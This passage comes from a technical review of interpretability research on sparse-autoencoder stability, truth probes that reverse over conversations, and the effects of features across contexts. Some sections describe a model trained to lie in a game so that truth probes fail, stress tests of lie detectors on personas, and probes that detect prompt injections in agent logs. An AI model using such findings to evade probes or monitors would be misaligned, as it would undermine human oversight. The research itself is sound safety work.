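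Training on more data doesn't remove all the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues' analysis suggests why. They prove that two SAEs trained on growing amounts of data will converge on the same features if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. The examples with ties violate the first condition, and random starting weights can violate the second by leading training to different local optima.

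Song and colleagues identify conditions under which a TopK dictionary is unique apart from the order and scaling of its features. These include near-perfect reconstruction and data that cover enough combinations of features. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs left about 11% of the variance unexplained, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

### Making dictionaries more reproducible

One proposed remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added

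λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Because they also held every decoder direction to length one, the penalty in practice affected only the encoder. Among features that were still active, the share that met the strict standard across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The features also became more useful for steering, with success rates rising from 6% to 13%, although the researchers could test only features that had a valid description.

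But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. One SAE kept about 1,700 out of 16,384. If 35% of these were shared, that would be about 600 features, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose, but by much less than their percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they didn't test this by comparing the result with an ordinary SAE of that size.

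The starting point of under 2% is puzzling, because Lim and colleagues found 64% on the same layer of the same model. Shorter training might explain the gap. Among the features in Lim and colleagues' runs that were clearly stable or unstable, the stable share was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. The strict standard can't explain the gap by itself, since fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features passed even the looser test on decoder directions.

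Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. During that training, however, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. These directions may help with reconstruction even though other runs rarely learn them.

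### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers must also choose how many features to train. A larger dictionary often divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several, which is called feature splitting. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for "bank" in the financial sense, and a larger one has separate features for banks in market reports and banks in court cases. If all three have the same decoder direction, best-match pairs both new features with the old one. One-to-one matching can pair only one of them with the old feature and must pair the other with an unrelated feature, so the result depends heavily on the matching rule.

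Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of split in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* They measure how similarly two features fire by averaging the product of their strengths and dividing by the typical size of each. If the parts never fire together and each matches the original's strength when it fires, a part's similarity to the original is √s, where s is its share of the original's average squared strength. With two equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.71, and with ten, each has only 0.32, even though every decoder cosine is 1.

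They propose replacing matching with a method that can split a feature among several partners. Each feature has a weight equal to its average squared strength. The method moves all the weight from one dictionary to the other with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty is larger for moves between less similar features. In the "bank" example, considered on its own, the method would split the old feature's weight between the two new features in proportion to their weights. Rare features also count for less than they do in a simple share of features matched.

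*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against the idea that a large enough dictionary would reach the smallest features. Researchers could hope for this if splitting always produced finer parts of the same things. Canonical units, as the paper uses the term, are a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature can be broken down further.

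"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features were new, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. To test whether features are atomic, the paper used a "meta-SAE", which is trained to rebuild each decoder direction of another SAE from a few other directions. Features of large SAEs often broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones. As a hypothetical example, a large SAE might have a feature for French cookery that decomposes into "French" and "food". A larger SAE can therefore contain features that a smaller one lacks without its features being more basic.

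Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task, unless someone finds a better way to identify canonical units. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the model's true features. However, failing to find canonical units doesn't prove that none exist. Chanin and colleagues' absorption experiment had four true features, but the SAE mixed them because that reduced its loss.

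### What agreement between runs leaves open

The number of features that come back when an SAE is retrained depends on both the model's activations and the training method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score well, so the problem showed up in the stability measurements but not in the description scores. Changing the sparsity or adding a penalty also changes how many features come back from the same model.

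Many runs may learn the same feature because they share a bias. A sparsity rule rewards every SAE trained with it for silencing the "starts with S" feature on the word "short", so the same exception could appear with every seed. If "plaintiff" nearly always occurs in court documents, every run on that text may merge the two concepts. Most of these studies also used the same data order for every run, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match.

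Features with the same decoder direction can also differ in the other senses of "the same meaning". Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct activations perfectly and contain features with identical decoder directions that never fire on the same token. Lim and colleagues' stable features did fire together, but they note that this doesn't show that matched features play the same role in the model.

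Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested that role directly in models that process images. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, separately ablated its match from another, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. The best rule for predicting a pass from the features' directions required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The shares may differ in language models, but the usual threshold of 0.7 is too low to guarantee a similar effect.

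A feature that passes this test may still not have a fixed meaning. Every seed might produce a feature for "bank" with the same direction and firing pattern, and ablating it might have the same effect in every run. But that effect could vary by sentence, removing "loan" from the likely next words in one and "river" in another.

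## Changing the context while holding the direction fixed

To test whether a direction keeps its meaning across texts, researchers can fix the direction, change only the text before a question, and check whether the direction still separates the same things. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this with a direction that separated true answers from false ones. By the end of some conversations, the answers to certain questions had reversed order along that direction.

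### A factuality probe and its margin

Their main model was Google's chat model Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, which balanced the yes and no answers. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. The generic questions were about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, or the model itself, such as whether it is a large language model. Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation.

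For each question, they inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply and recorded the residual stream at that token. This let them see how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given. They then trained a linear probe on the generic questions, with no earlier conversation, to tell true answers from false ones. The probe gives an answer with activation h the score

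φ = w·h + b

They summarise a set of questions by its margin,

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

where a_i⁺ is the true answer to question q_i and a_i⁻ is the false one. The constant b cancels, and the direction w is fixed, so only a change in the activations can change the margin.

An invented example with two questions shows how it works:

| | True answer's score | False answer's score | Difference |
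|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before the conversation | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Question 2, before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Question 1, after the conversation | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Question 2, after the conversation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 7 to −2, although the probe still ranks the answers to question 2 correctly. A negative margin therefore doesn't mean every question has flipped. The margin also stays the same when the scores of both answers shift equally. One of the real conversations moved the scores of all answers somewhat towards the false side, which can't be seen from the margin alone.

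### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which the user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. Two examples follow, including one in which the model says that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the opening exchange, the probe separated true and false answers much less well, and after the examples, it ranked false answers above true ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

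These reversals may occur because, without an earlier conversation, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could have learned either property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the labels "true bit" and "answer the game calls for" are identical on every example, whereas with rivals they are always opposite.

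Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies was then tested on pairs of conversations with rivals, one for each value of the bit stated in the prompt, and ranked them correctly less than 1% of the time. A probe trained on both allies and rivals ranked them perfectly from the same activations. It also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result shows that a probe for truth can score far below chance while the activations contain the true bit. The better probe may only be detecting a copy of the bit retained from the prompt.

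Lampinen and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set. They then refitted the probe, whose direction now had to separate true from false answers whether or not the model was told to invert them. They used this probe in the conversations that follow, though the original gave similar results.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

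One conversation, taken from earlier published work, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers inserted both scripts as if it had and tested the probe after each turn. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both. The margin for consciousness questions also became negative when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages.

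The model's own answers changed in a similar way. This table shows how often they were correct:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

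After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, so it had not become unreliable in general or started inverting all its answers. Its accuracy on questions about its own identity also fell, perhaps because it had been playing a god. Lampinen and colleagues included this conversation partly because questions about chakras have clearer correct answers than questions about consciousness.

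The reversals can happen quickly. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the user says the model is under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the chakras margin substantially back towards its starting point, but not above zero. It also reduced the margin for generic questions, even though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly, so the margin can change without a corresponding change in behaviour.

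Stories affected the probe's scores far less than conversations did. Scores for related questions hardly changed after a script in which the model writes a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether size itself is responsible or whether the smallest model makes poorer use of long contexts.

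They also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for scores that are consistent across the two answers to each question. Its directions also often reversed on the conversation topics, and after a conversation they often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

### Did the direction change its meaning?

These results could mean that the direction represents truth at the start of the conversation and something else at the end, or that it always tracked what the character the model is playing would assert, which is usually true.

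The generic questions are evidence against a complete change in the direction's meaning. If the direction had come to represent falsehood, the margin on these questions would have reversed too. The activations switched sides only for certain topics, as we would expect if the direction tracked the character's views, since a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

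The refit with opposite-day prompts doesn't exclude this explanation. Consider a question about chakras to which the true answer is "no":

| Context | True answer | Answer the model should give | Answer its character believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakras conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

A character playing the opposite-day game knows the answers are wrong, so its beliefs still match the truth. Training on opposite-day examples can therefore make the probe insensitive to instructions about what to say, but it can't make the probe distinguish truth from sincere belief. The two differ only in the chakras conversation, which was not in the training data.

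The probe's direction could also combine two features whose meanings never change, in which case the label "factuality" was wrong from the start. Suppose T is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, S is 1 for an answer the character believes and −1 for one it rejects, and the probe's score is T + 2S. With no conversation, a true answer scores 3 and a false one −3. After the chakras conversation, the true answer to a question about chakras has T = 1 and S = −1, so it scores −1, and the false answer scores 1. The true answer's score minus the false answer's has gone from 6 to −2 for questions about chakras, but is still 6 for generic questions.

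To look for a separate truth feature, a researcher could train a new probe after the chakras conversation. Training it only on questions about chakras wouldn't work. The character is wrong about all of them, so a probe for the character's beliefs, with its sign reversed, would look like a perfect probe for truth. The training set would also need generic questions, on which truth and the character's beliefs agree. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes only on generic questions, so their results don't show whether a separate truth feature exists.

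They favour the role-based explanation. It fits the swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories, since writing a story about the sun is different from claiming to live there. It also fits the similar results for scripts and for Gemma's own replies. But they did not identify the mechanism behind the changes, and they tested only a few conversations and concepts. They add that asking a question may itself alter the role the model is playing.

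Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change with a different set-up. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play characters such as Darwin and scored false statements that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. Truth probes gave these statements scores close to those of false statements that the character would have rejected, so the probes do not always track a character's beliefs. The prompt did shift scores slightly in favour of the believed statements for all 15 characters. The direction that separates what a character would believe from what it would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

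Several differences between the two studies might explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues used prompts that described a character's life and times, while the model's replies in the chakras conversation contained claims about the same topic as the test questions. The probes may also have learned different things, since Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary true and false statements. The placement of the text is probably not the main reason. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's reply, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put statements in the model's reply.

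Small changes in where a probe reads activations or what it is trained on can strongly affect what it detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a truth probe performed close to chance on models playing personas who deny facts. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised its score from 0.63 to 0.90. The best version was also trained on questions that forced the model to give the opposite answer. Similar training examples did not prevent the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, possibly because playing a persona who denies facts is closer to playing an opposite-day game than to playing a believer in chakras.

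Using one fixed probe in every context makes results comparable, but it doesn't guarantee the right interpretation. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 prompts for the same secret-bit game. In conversations with rivals, probes retrained for each prompt scored from 0.08 to 1.00 at ordering the bits, where 0.5 is chance. A single fixed probe scored between 0.88 and 1.00, so most of the variation came from the retraining.

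Fixed probes fared worse in another experiment. Jayabahu took probes from a game where the prompt stated the bit and used them in a game where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Their scores fell as low as 0.28. New probes reached 1.00, so the activations still contained the bit, but the old directions no longer identified it.

### Steering before and after a conversation

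A probe can only show what the activations contain, so Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model to test effects on behaviour. They used a separately trained direction, taken from the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer to a generic question was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, its effect on questions about consciousness was similar to its effect without the conversation.

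So the same vector's downstream effect reversed in one conversation but not in the other. This shows that a steering test with no earlier conversation can give the wrong sign for the same test run after a conversation. The results don't establish what the factuality direction does, because that direction came from the token that contains the answer, where the answer is already determined. Finding out how often effects vary across ordinary contexts would require tests on many more features.

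### Familiar words in a new arrangement

A prompt can also change how the activations of familiar words relate to one another. Park and colleagues (2025) showed this with a method that Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat in *Priors in Time*. The researchers draw a small graph, a set of points with links between some of them, and give each point a common word such as "apple" or "car". They then take a long random walk along the links and write down the word at each point they visit. The list looks like nonsense to anyone who doesn't know the graph.

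Once the model has processed enough of the list, it starts to predict words linked to the current one. When Lubana and colleagues plotted Gemma-2-2B's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the layout of the words matched the graph. The model couldn't have learned this arrangement in training, because the researchers made it up. If "apple" and "car" are neighbours in the graph, their activations end up close together, although the words have little to do with each other in ordinary text.

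The usual meaning of "apple" could remain in the directions that a two-direction plot leaves out. The model might also produce the plot's shape by mixing recent words into each activation. Suppose the activation for "apple" is the word's usual vector plus half the average vector of its neighbours. If one neighbour is "car", a fixed probe for vehicles will give "apple" a higher score than usual. The features for fruit and vehicles would be unchanged, but a researcher who assumed the score described only the current word would be misled.

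### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about time

Lampinen and colleagues tested probes, not SAE features, but they point out that researchers usually interpret an SAE feature as having the same meaning throughout a text. Lubana and colleagues examine a related assumption in the training objective. For a text of T tokens, an SAE minimises

Σ_t ‖h_t − Dz_t‖² + λ Σ_t R(z_t)

where h_t is the activation at token t, D is the matrix of decoder directions, z_t is the list of feature strengths, and R is the sparsity penalty. (The formula omits the bias.) In Bayesian terms, this is a search for the most probable strengths given the activations. The reconstruction error corresponds to the likelihood, and the penalty corresponds to a prior:

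P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ_t R(z_t)) = Π_t exp(−λ R(z_t))

The prior is a product of identical factors, one per token, so it treats the tokens as independent. For instance, if the penalty is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ, a feature that fires at strength 1 on ten tokens adds 10λ to the loss, whether those tokens form one sentence or come from ten unrelated documents. Under the prior, about as many features should also be active at the start of a text as at the end.

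Lubana and colleagues found that language model activations are non-stationary, meaning that their statistics change with position in the text. As a text goes on, activations vary in steadily more dimensions, and how strongly an activation correlates with earlier ones depends on its position. The preceding 500 activations were enough to reconstruct up to 80% of the variance in the current one. By chance, 500 random vectors in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for only about 22% of the variance in another random vector.

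Such a mismatch could make features look less stable than they are. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the number of features the SAE can use per token, an accurate SAE must switch between sets of features for nearby activations. A feature could therefore stop firing late in a text because the SAE has reached its limit on active features, even though the property it represents is still present.

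However, a prior of independence doesn't force the learned features to be independent. If a topic continues for a whole paragraph, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by keeping the same feature active throughout. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of persistence in the activations that ordinary SAEs decompose. After a feature fired, later activations remained more aligned than usual with its decoder direction. This alignment lasted longer in real documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences, so it depended partly on context beyond the sentence.

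### Separating what is predictable from what is new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

h_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

The predictable part, p_t, comes from an attention step that combines information from earlier tokens. The new part, n_t, comes from an ordinary SAE applied to the remainder, and only this part has to be sparse. The method reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard SAEs did.

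The predictable part was much better at showing structure that extends over many tokens. In stories, it was similar for tokens within an event and different across events. In chat data, it separated the user's messages from the model's replies, and with the random-walk prompts it recovered the shape of the graph. Lubana and colleagues also used the predictable part to change the model's predictions in the nine-word graph, by replacing the last word's representation with another word's. The predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words, which none of the other methods could achieve.

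Some of these patterns may come from the method itself. A weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the model does, so it tends to stay similar within an event. A random walk also visits linked words close together, so averaging recent words would reproduce some of the graph's structure. The changed predictions are better evidence that the model uses this information, although five of the nine words failed the test.

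The predictable part also isn't sparse, so it doesn't give researchers a short list of features to label. It makes up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, compared with about 65% for the new part. To learn what distinguishes one token from another, researchers would still have to rely mostly on the SAE features. Those features retain the assumption of independence over time, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

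### Features that stay active

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAE but reward some features for staying consistent from one token to the next. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, such as the topic of a text, and leave the rest for details such as grammar. If z_i,t lists the strengths of the high-level features at token t of text i, the main part of the extra loss is

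−log [ exp(s(z_i,t, z_i,t−1)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i,t, z_j,t−1)) ]

where s is cosine similarity and j runs over all the texts in the batch. The loss falls when a token's high-level features resemble those of the previous token in the same text more than those from other texts. With two texts, it is 0.69 if both similarities are 0.5 and 0.37 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. Comparing with other texts matters because an SAE could otherwise satisfy the loss by keeping the same features active everywhere.

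On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs were better than standard ones at identifying a text's subject and which text a token came from, and nearly as good at identifying parts of speech. They explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE, and their labels scored equally well. Steering with their high-level features also gave a better balance between adding the intended concept and keeping the text coherent.

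The extra loss concentrated the smooth features in the high-level group but made the dictionary as a whole no smoother than a BatchTopK dictionary. This separation may be fragile. Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level group was smoother on Pythia-160M, but Luo and colleagues trained their own version and found the reverse. The groups also didn't differ clearly in how long their signals persisted.

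Luo and colleagues therefore let each feature learn how long it should last. Their persistent SAE first computes an ordinary sparse strength a_t for each feature and then updates a running state:

u_t = λu_t−1 + (1 − λ)a_t

The decoder uses u_t, and each feature has its own learned λ (unrelated to the sparsity penalty). Without new input, a feature's state halves after one token when λ = 0.5, about seven when λ = 0.9, and about 69 when λ = 0.99. After training, most features faded quickly, but a small group lasted much longer.

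These SAEs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations as well as a BatchTopK SAE did. A probe using only the fraction of features with the largest λ could recover most of the information about a text's subject, and selecting those features requires no subject labels. But slow features were harder to describe from the text that activates them: descriptions of the slowest 1% scored 0.79, versus 0.89 for the fastest half. Slow features also fired relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, so reading the tokens that activate them may reveal little about what they retain.

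Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features help a fixed probe keep working later in a text. They ran Gemma-2-2B on records of AI agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. Some records contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. They trained probes at the end of the untrusted text to detect the injection, then applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. The performance of the probes that used standard SAE features fell towards chance, while the probe that used slow features did better.

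Part of this advantage comes from memory that the SAE adds. Its running state can preserve a signal after it has disappeared from the language model's activations, so the probe's success doesn't prove that the model still represents the injection. Luo and colleagues think the running state and renewed firing of the same features both contribute.

They also asked Gemma-2-2B whether an injection had occurred and steered it with directions built from the features the probes had used. Directions from slow features had the largest effect and pushed the model towards "yes" at every distance. Directions from standard SAE features had small effects, some in the wrong direction. These steering results are better evidence of a stable meaning than persistent firing, because the running state plays no part once the researchers add a direction to the model's activations. But the later text continued the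 same task rather than giving the model a new role, so the test doesn't cover the kind of change that reversed the steering effect after the chakras conversation.

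## Testing whether a feature has the same effect in every context

A sparse feature always adds the same vector, scaled by its strength, but its effect on the model's output also depends on the later layers. The steering direction that reversed after the chakras conversation shows that those layers don't always process a given vector in the same way. To measure how much effects vary, researchers have removed or added the same direction in many texts.

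### Why one direction can have many effects

Removing feature i subtracts z_i d_i from the activation. If the change is small, its effect on the logits is roughly

Δ ≈ −z_i J_c d_i

where the matrix J_c holds the slope of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation in context c. If J_c were the same in every context, the effects would all point in one direction and differ only in size. Three parts of a transformer make it vary.

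First, the MLP can make a feature's effect depend on context. Suppose a feature fires on every "bank" with strength f. Let m be 1 in texts about money and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 in texts about rivers and 0 otherwise. One neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(f + m − 1) and raises the logit of "loan", while another computes ReLU(f + r − 1) and raises the logit of "river". When f is 1, removing the feature lowers the logit of "loan" in a text about money and the logit of "river" in a text about rivers.

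Normalisation can also make the same change to an activation have different effects in different contexts, because the model rescales each activation to a standard length before using it in the next computation. For example, subtracting (1, 0) from (3, 0) leaves (2, 0), which points in the same direction, so rescaling cancels the change. But subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 2) leaves (0, 2), which points in a different direction, so the change persists after rescaling.

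In attention, the model compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies information from the tokens that match best. If a feature changes the query, removing the feature changes which tokens the model copies from, so the effect on the output depends on what the earlier tokens are.

To find features that redirect attention, Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key weights. They then removed each candidate and compared the effect with that of removing another feature that fired at the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length. Candidates selected for their effect on queries typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as the comparison features, and those selected for keys at least nine times as much. But they tested each feature only on the text that activated it most strongly, so they didn't measure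 whether it has the same effect in other text.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure what activates a feature separately from how the feature affects the output. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely a listed token becomes when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

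One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering moderately with it produces fluent sentences that mention hair.

Few features scored high on both measures. In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma models, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

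A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. The "primary" feature does so through later layers that predict what follows "primary". In a text about politics, that might be "election" instead of "school". Features in early layers pass through more of these computations, so we might expect their effects to vary more.

Filtering by output score makes steering more effective. On the AxBench benchmark, keeping only features with scores of at least 0.1 raised the steering score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues also report a nearly threefold improvement over earlier published results for SAEs, but their unfiltered features already beat those results. Because the output score comes from one prompt, it can identify features that have an effect but can't establish whether that effect is the same in every context.

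Scores based on activations can miss a feature's effect entirely. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect implied by a probe with the effect of ablating the feature. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe implied little or no change in 29% to 37% of cases where ablation had an effect. In nearly all of these cases, the feature had fired earlier in the text but not at the final token, which was the only one the probe read.

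### A cloud of effects

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues test whether a feature's effect is the same across contexts with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). For each feature, they take up to 64 contexts in which it fires at the final token. In each context, they run the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, and calculate

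Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

This gives a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. We can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per token, so the effects from all the contexts form a cloud of points.

To compare directions instead of sizes, they rescale each effect to a vector v_i of length one and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

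C = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠k} v_i · v_k

A feature counts as having a single direction if C is at least 0.80. With many contexts, this means the average cosine between an effect and the mean direction of the effects is at least about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

The "bank" feature above would fail if half the texts were about money and half about rivers. Its effects on "loan" and "river" are perpendicular, so C would be about 0.5. FEGA then checks whether the effects lie along one line but with opposite signs, form a few tight groups, or stay within a few dimensions. The "bank" effects would form two groups. Hoang and colleagues warn that such groups don't establish that a feature has several meanings, since differences between prompts could also produce them. If the effects fit none of these patterns, FEGA classifies them as diffuse when they spread over many dimensions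 and as undefined otherwise.

### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues distinguish two roles a feature might have. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris may be relevant both to a question about the capital of France and to a comparison of tourist destinations, so its effects might be similar in both. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the context supplies.

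They studied activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features. Two were a ReLU and a TopK SAE, and the third was a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. They used four tasks to find pointer-like features:

- In Literal Sequence Copying, a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
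- In Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label when one set appears among other words.
- In PrOntoQA, the model applies rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- In Token Translation, the model sees several translated words and has to translate a new one. This task is a mixture, because the prompt sets the language but the model must already know the word.

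For each task, they selected features that fired at the final token in at least 90% of the examples and were consistent across different kinds of prompt. They found value-like features using a fifth task, RAVEL, which asks which country a city is in. They looked for a set of features that could be copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris to make the model answer "Japan", without changing other facts such as the city's language.

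The pointer-like features matter to their tasks. Hoang and colleagues used only examples that the model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the nine TopK features selected for Word Content lowered it to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left an average accuracy of 93.6%. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, accuracy fell more when they removed the selected features than when they removed the controls. The smallest drop came from removing five ReLU features in the copying task, which left 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

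Some of these features work in more than one task. The reported overlap implies that four of the five TopK features for copying are also among the nine for Word Content. None of the features selected for the four tasks was in the value-like set.

The clouds, however, rarely had a single direction:

| Features | Number analysed | Single direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
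| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |

The table leaves out about 45% of the selected value-like features because they had too few usable contexts. The pointer-like row counts a feature once for each task it was selected for. In the other rows, the remaining 1% or less of features had effects that either lay along one line with opposite signs or formed groups.

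Value-like features were much more likely than pointer-like ones to have effects confined to a few dimensions, but no more likely to have effects in a single direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might promote "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another, depending on the wording.

In that case, a feature that always supports the same answer could fail the test. Suppose removing the France feature lowers "France" by 2 in both prompts, raises "Japan" by 2 in the first, and raises "Spanish" by 2 in the second. The cosine between the effects on these three tokens, (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2), is only 0.5.

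Small changes to the logits of irrelevant tokens can also dominate a comparison of a feature's effects across contexts. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If removing a feature changes the answer's logit by 2 and every other logit by 0.01, the other tokens account for about 86% of the effect vector's squared length. A feature's effect vectors could therefore vary widely between contexts even if its effect on the answer is steady.

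FEGA includes any effect longer than 10⁻¹² and rescales it to length one, so if a feature barely changes the output, rounding errors in the model's arithmetic could determine much of the effect's apparent direction. The accuracy tests don't rule this out because they remove features in groups, as does the masking of unstable features in GPT-2. A single feature's effect might be small even if the group is essential, for instance if other features carry the same information, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out.

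The choice of baseline could also affect the results. Hoang and colleagues measure each effect against the SAE's reconstruction so that reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the feature's effect. But the later layers then receive an activation that lacks whatever the SAE missed, so they may respond differently than in normal use. The accuracy tests avoid this by adding the missing part back.

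These measurements all come from one layer of one small model, use highly structured prompts, and cover only the output at the final token. A feature might have a consistent effect on the next layer that becomes inconsistent only in later layers, before it reaches the logits. Hoang and colleagues propose to check this by measuring effects at successive layers.

### Steering vectors that work backwards

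Researchers have also tested steering vectors, which don't come from an SAE. To make one, they collect questions with two possible answers, one that shows a certain behaviour and one that doesn't, and average the difference in activations at the answer token:

v = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

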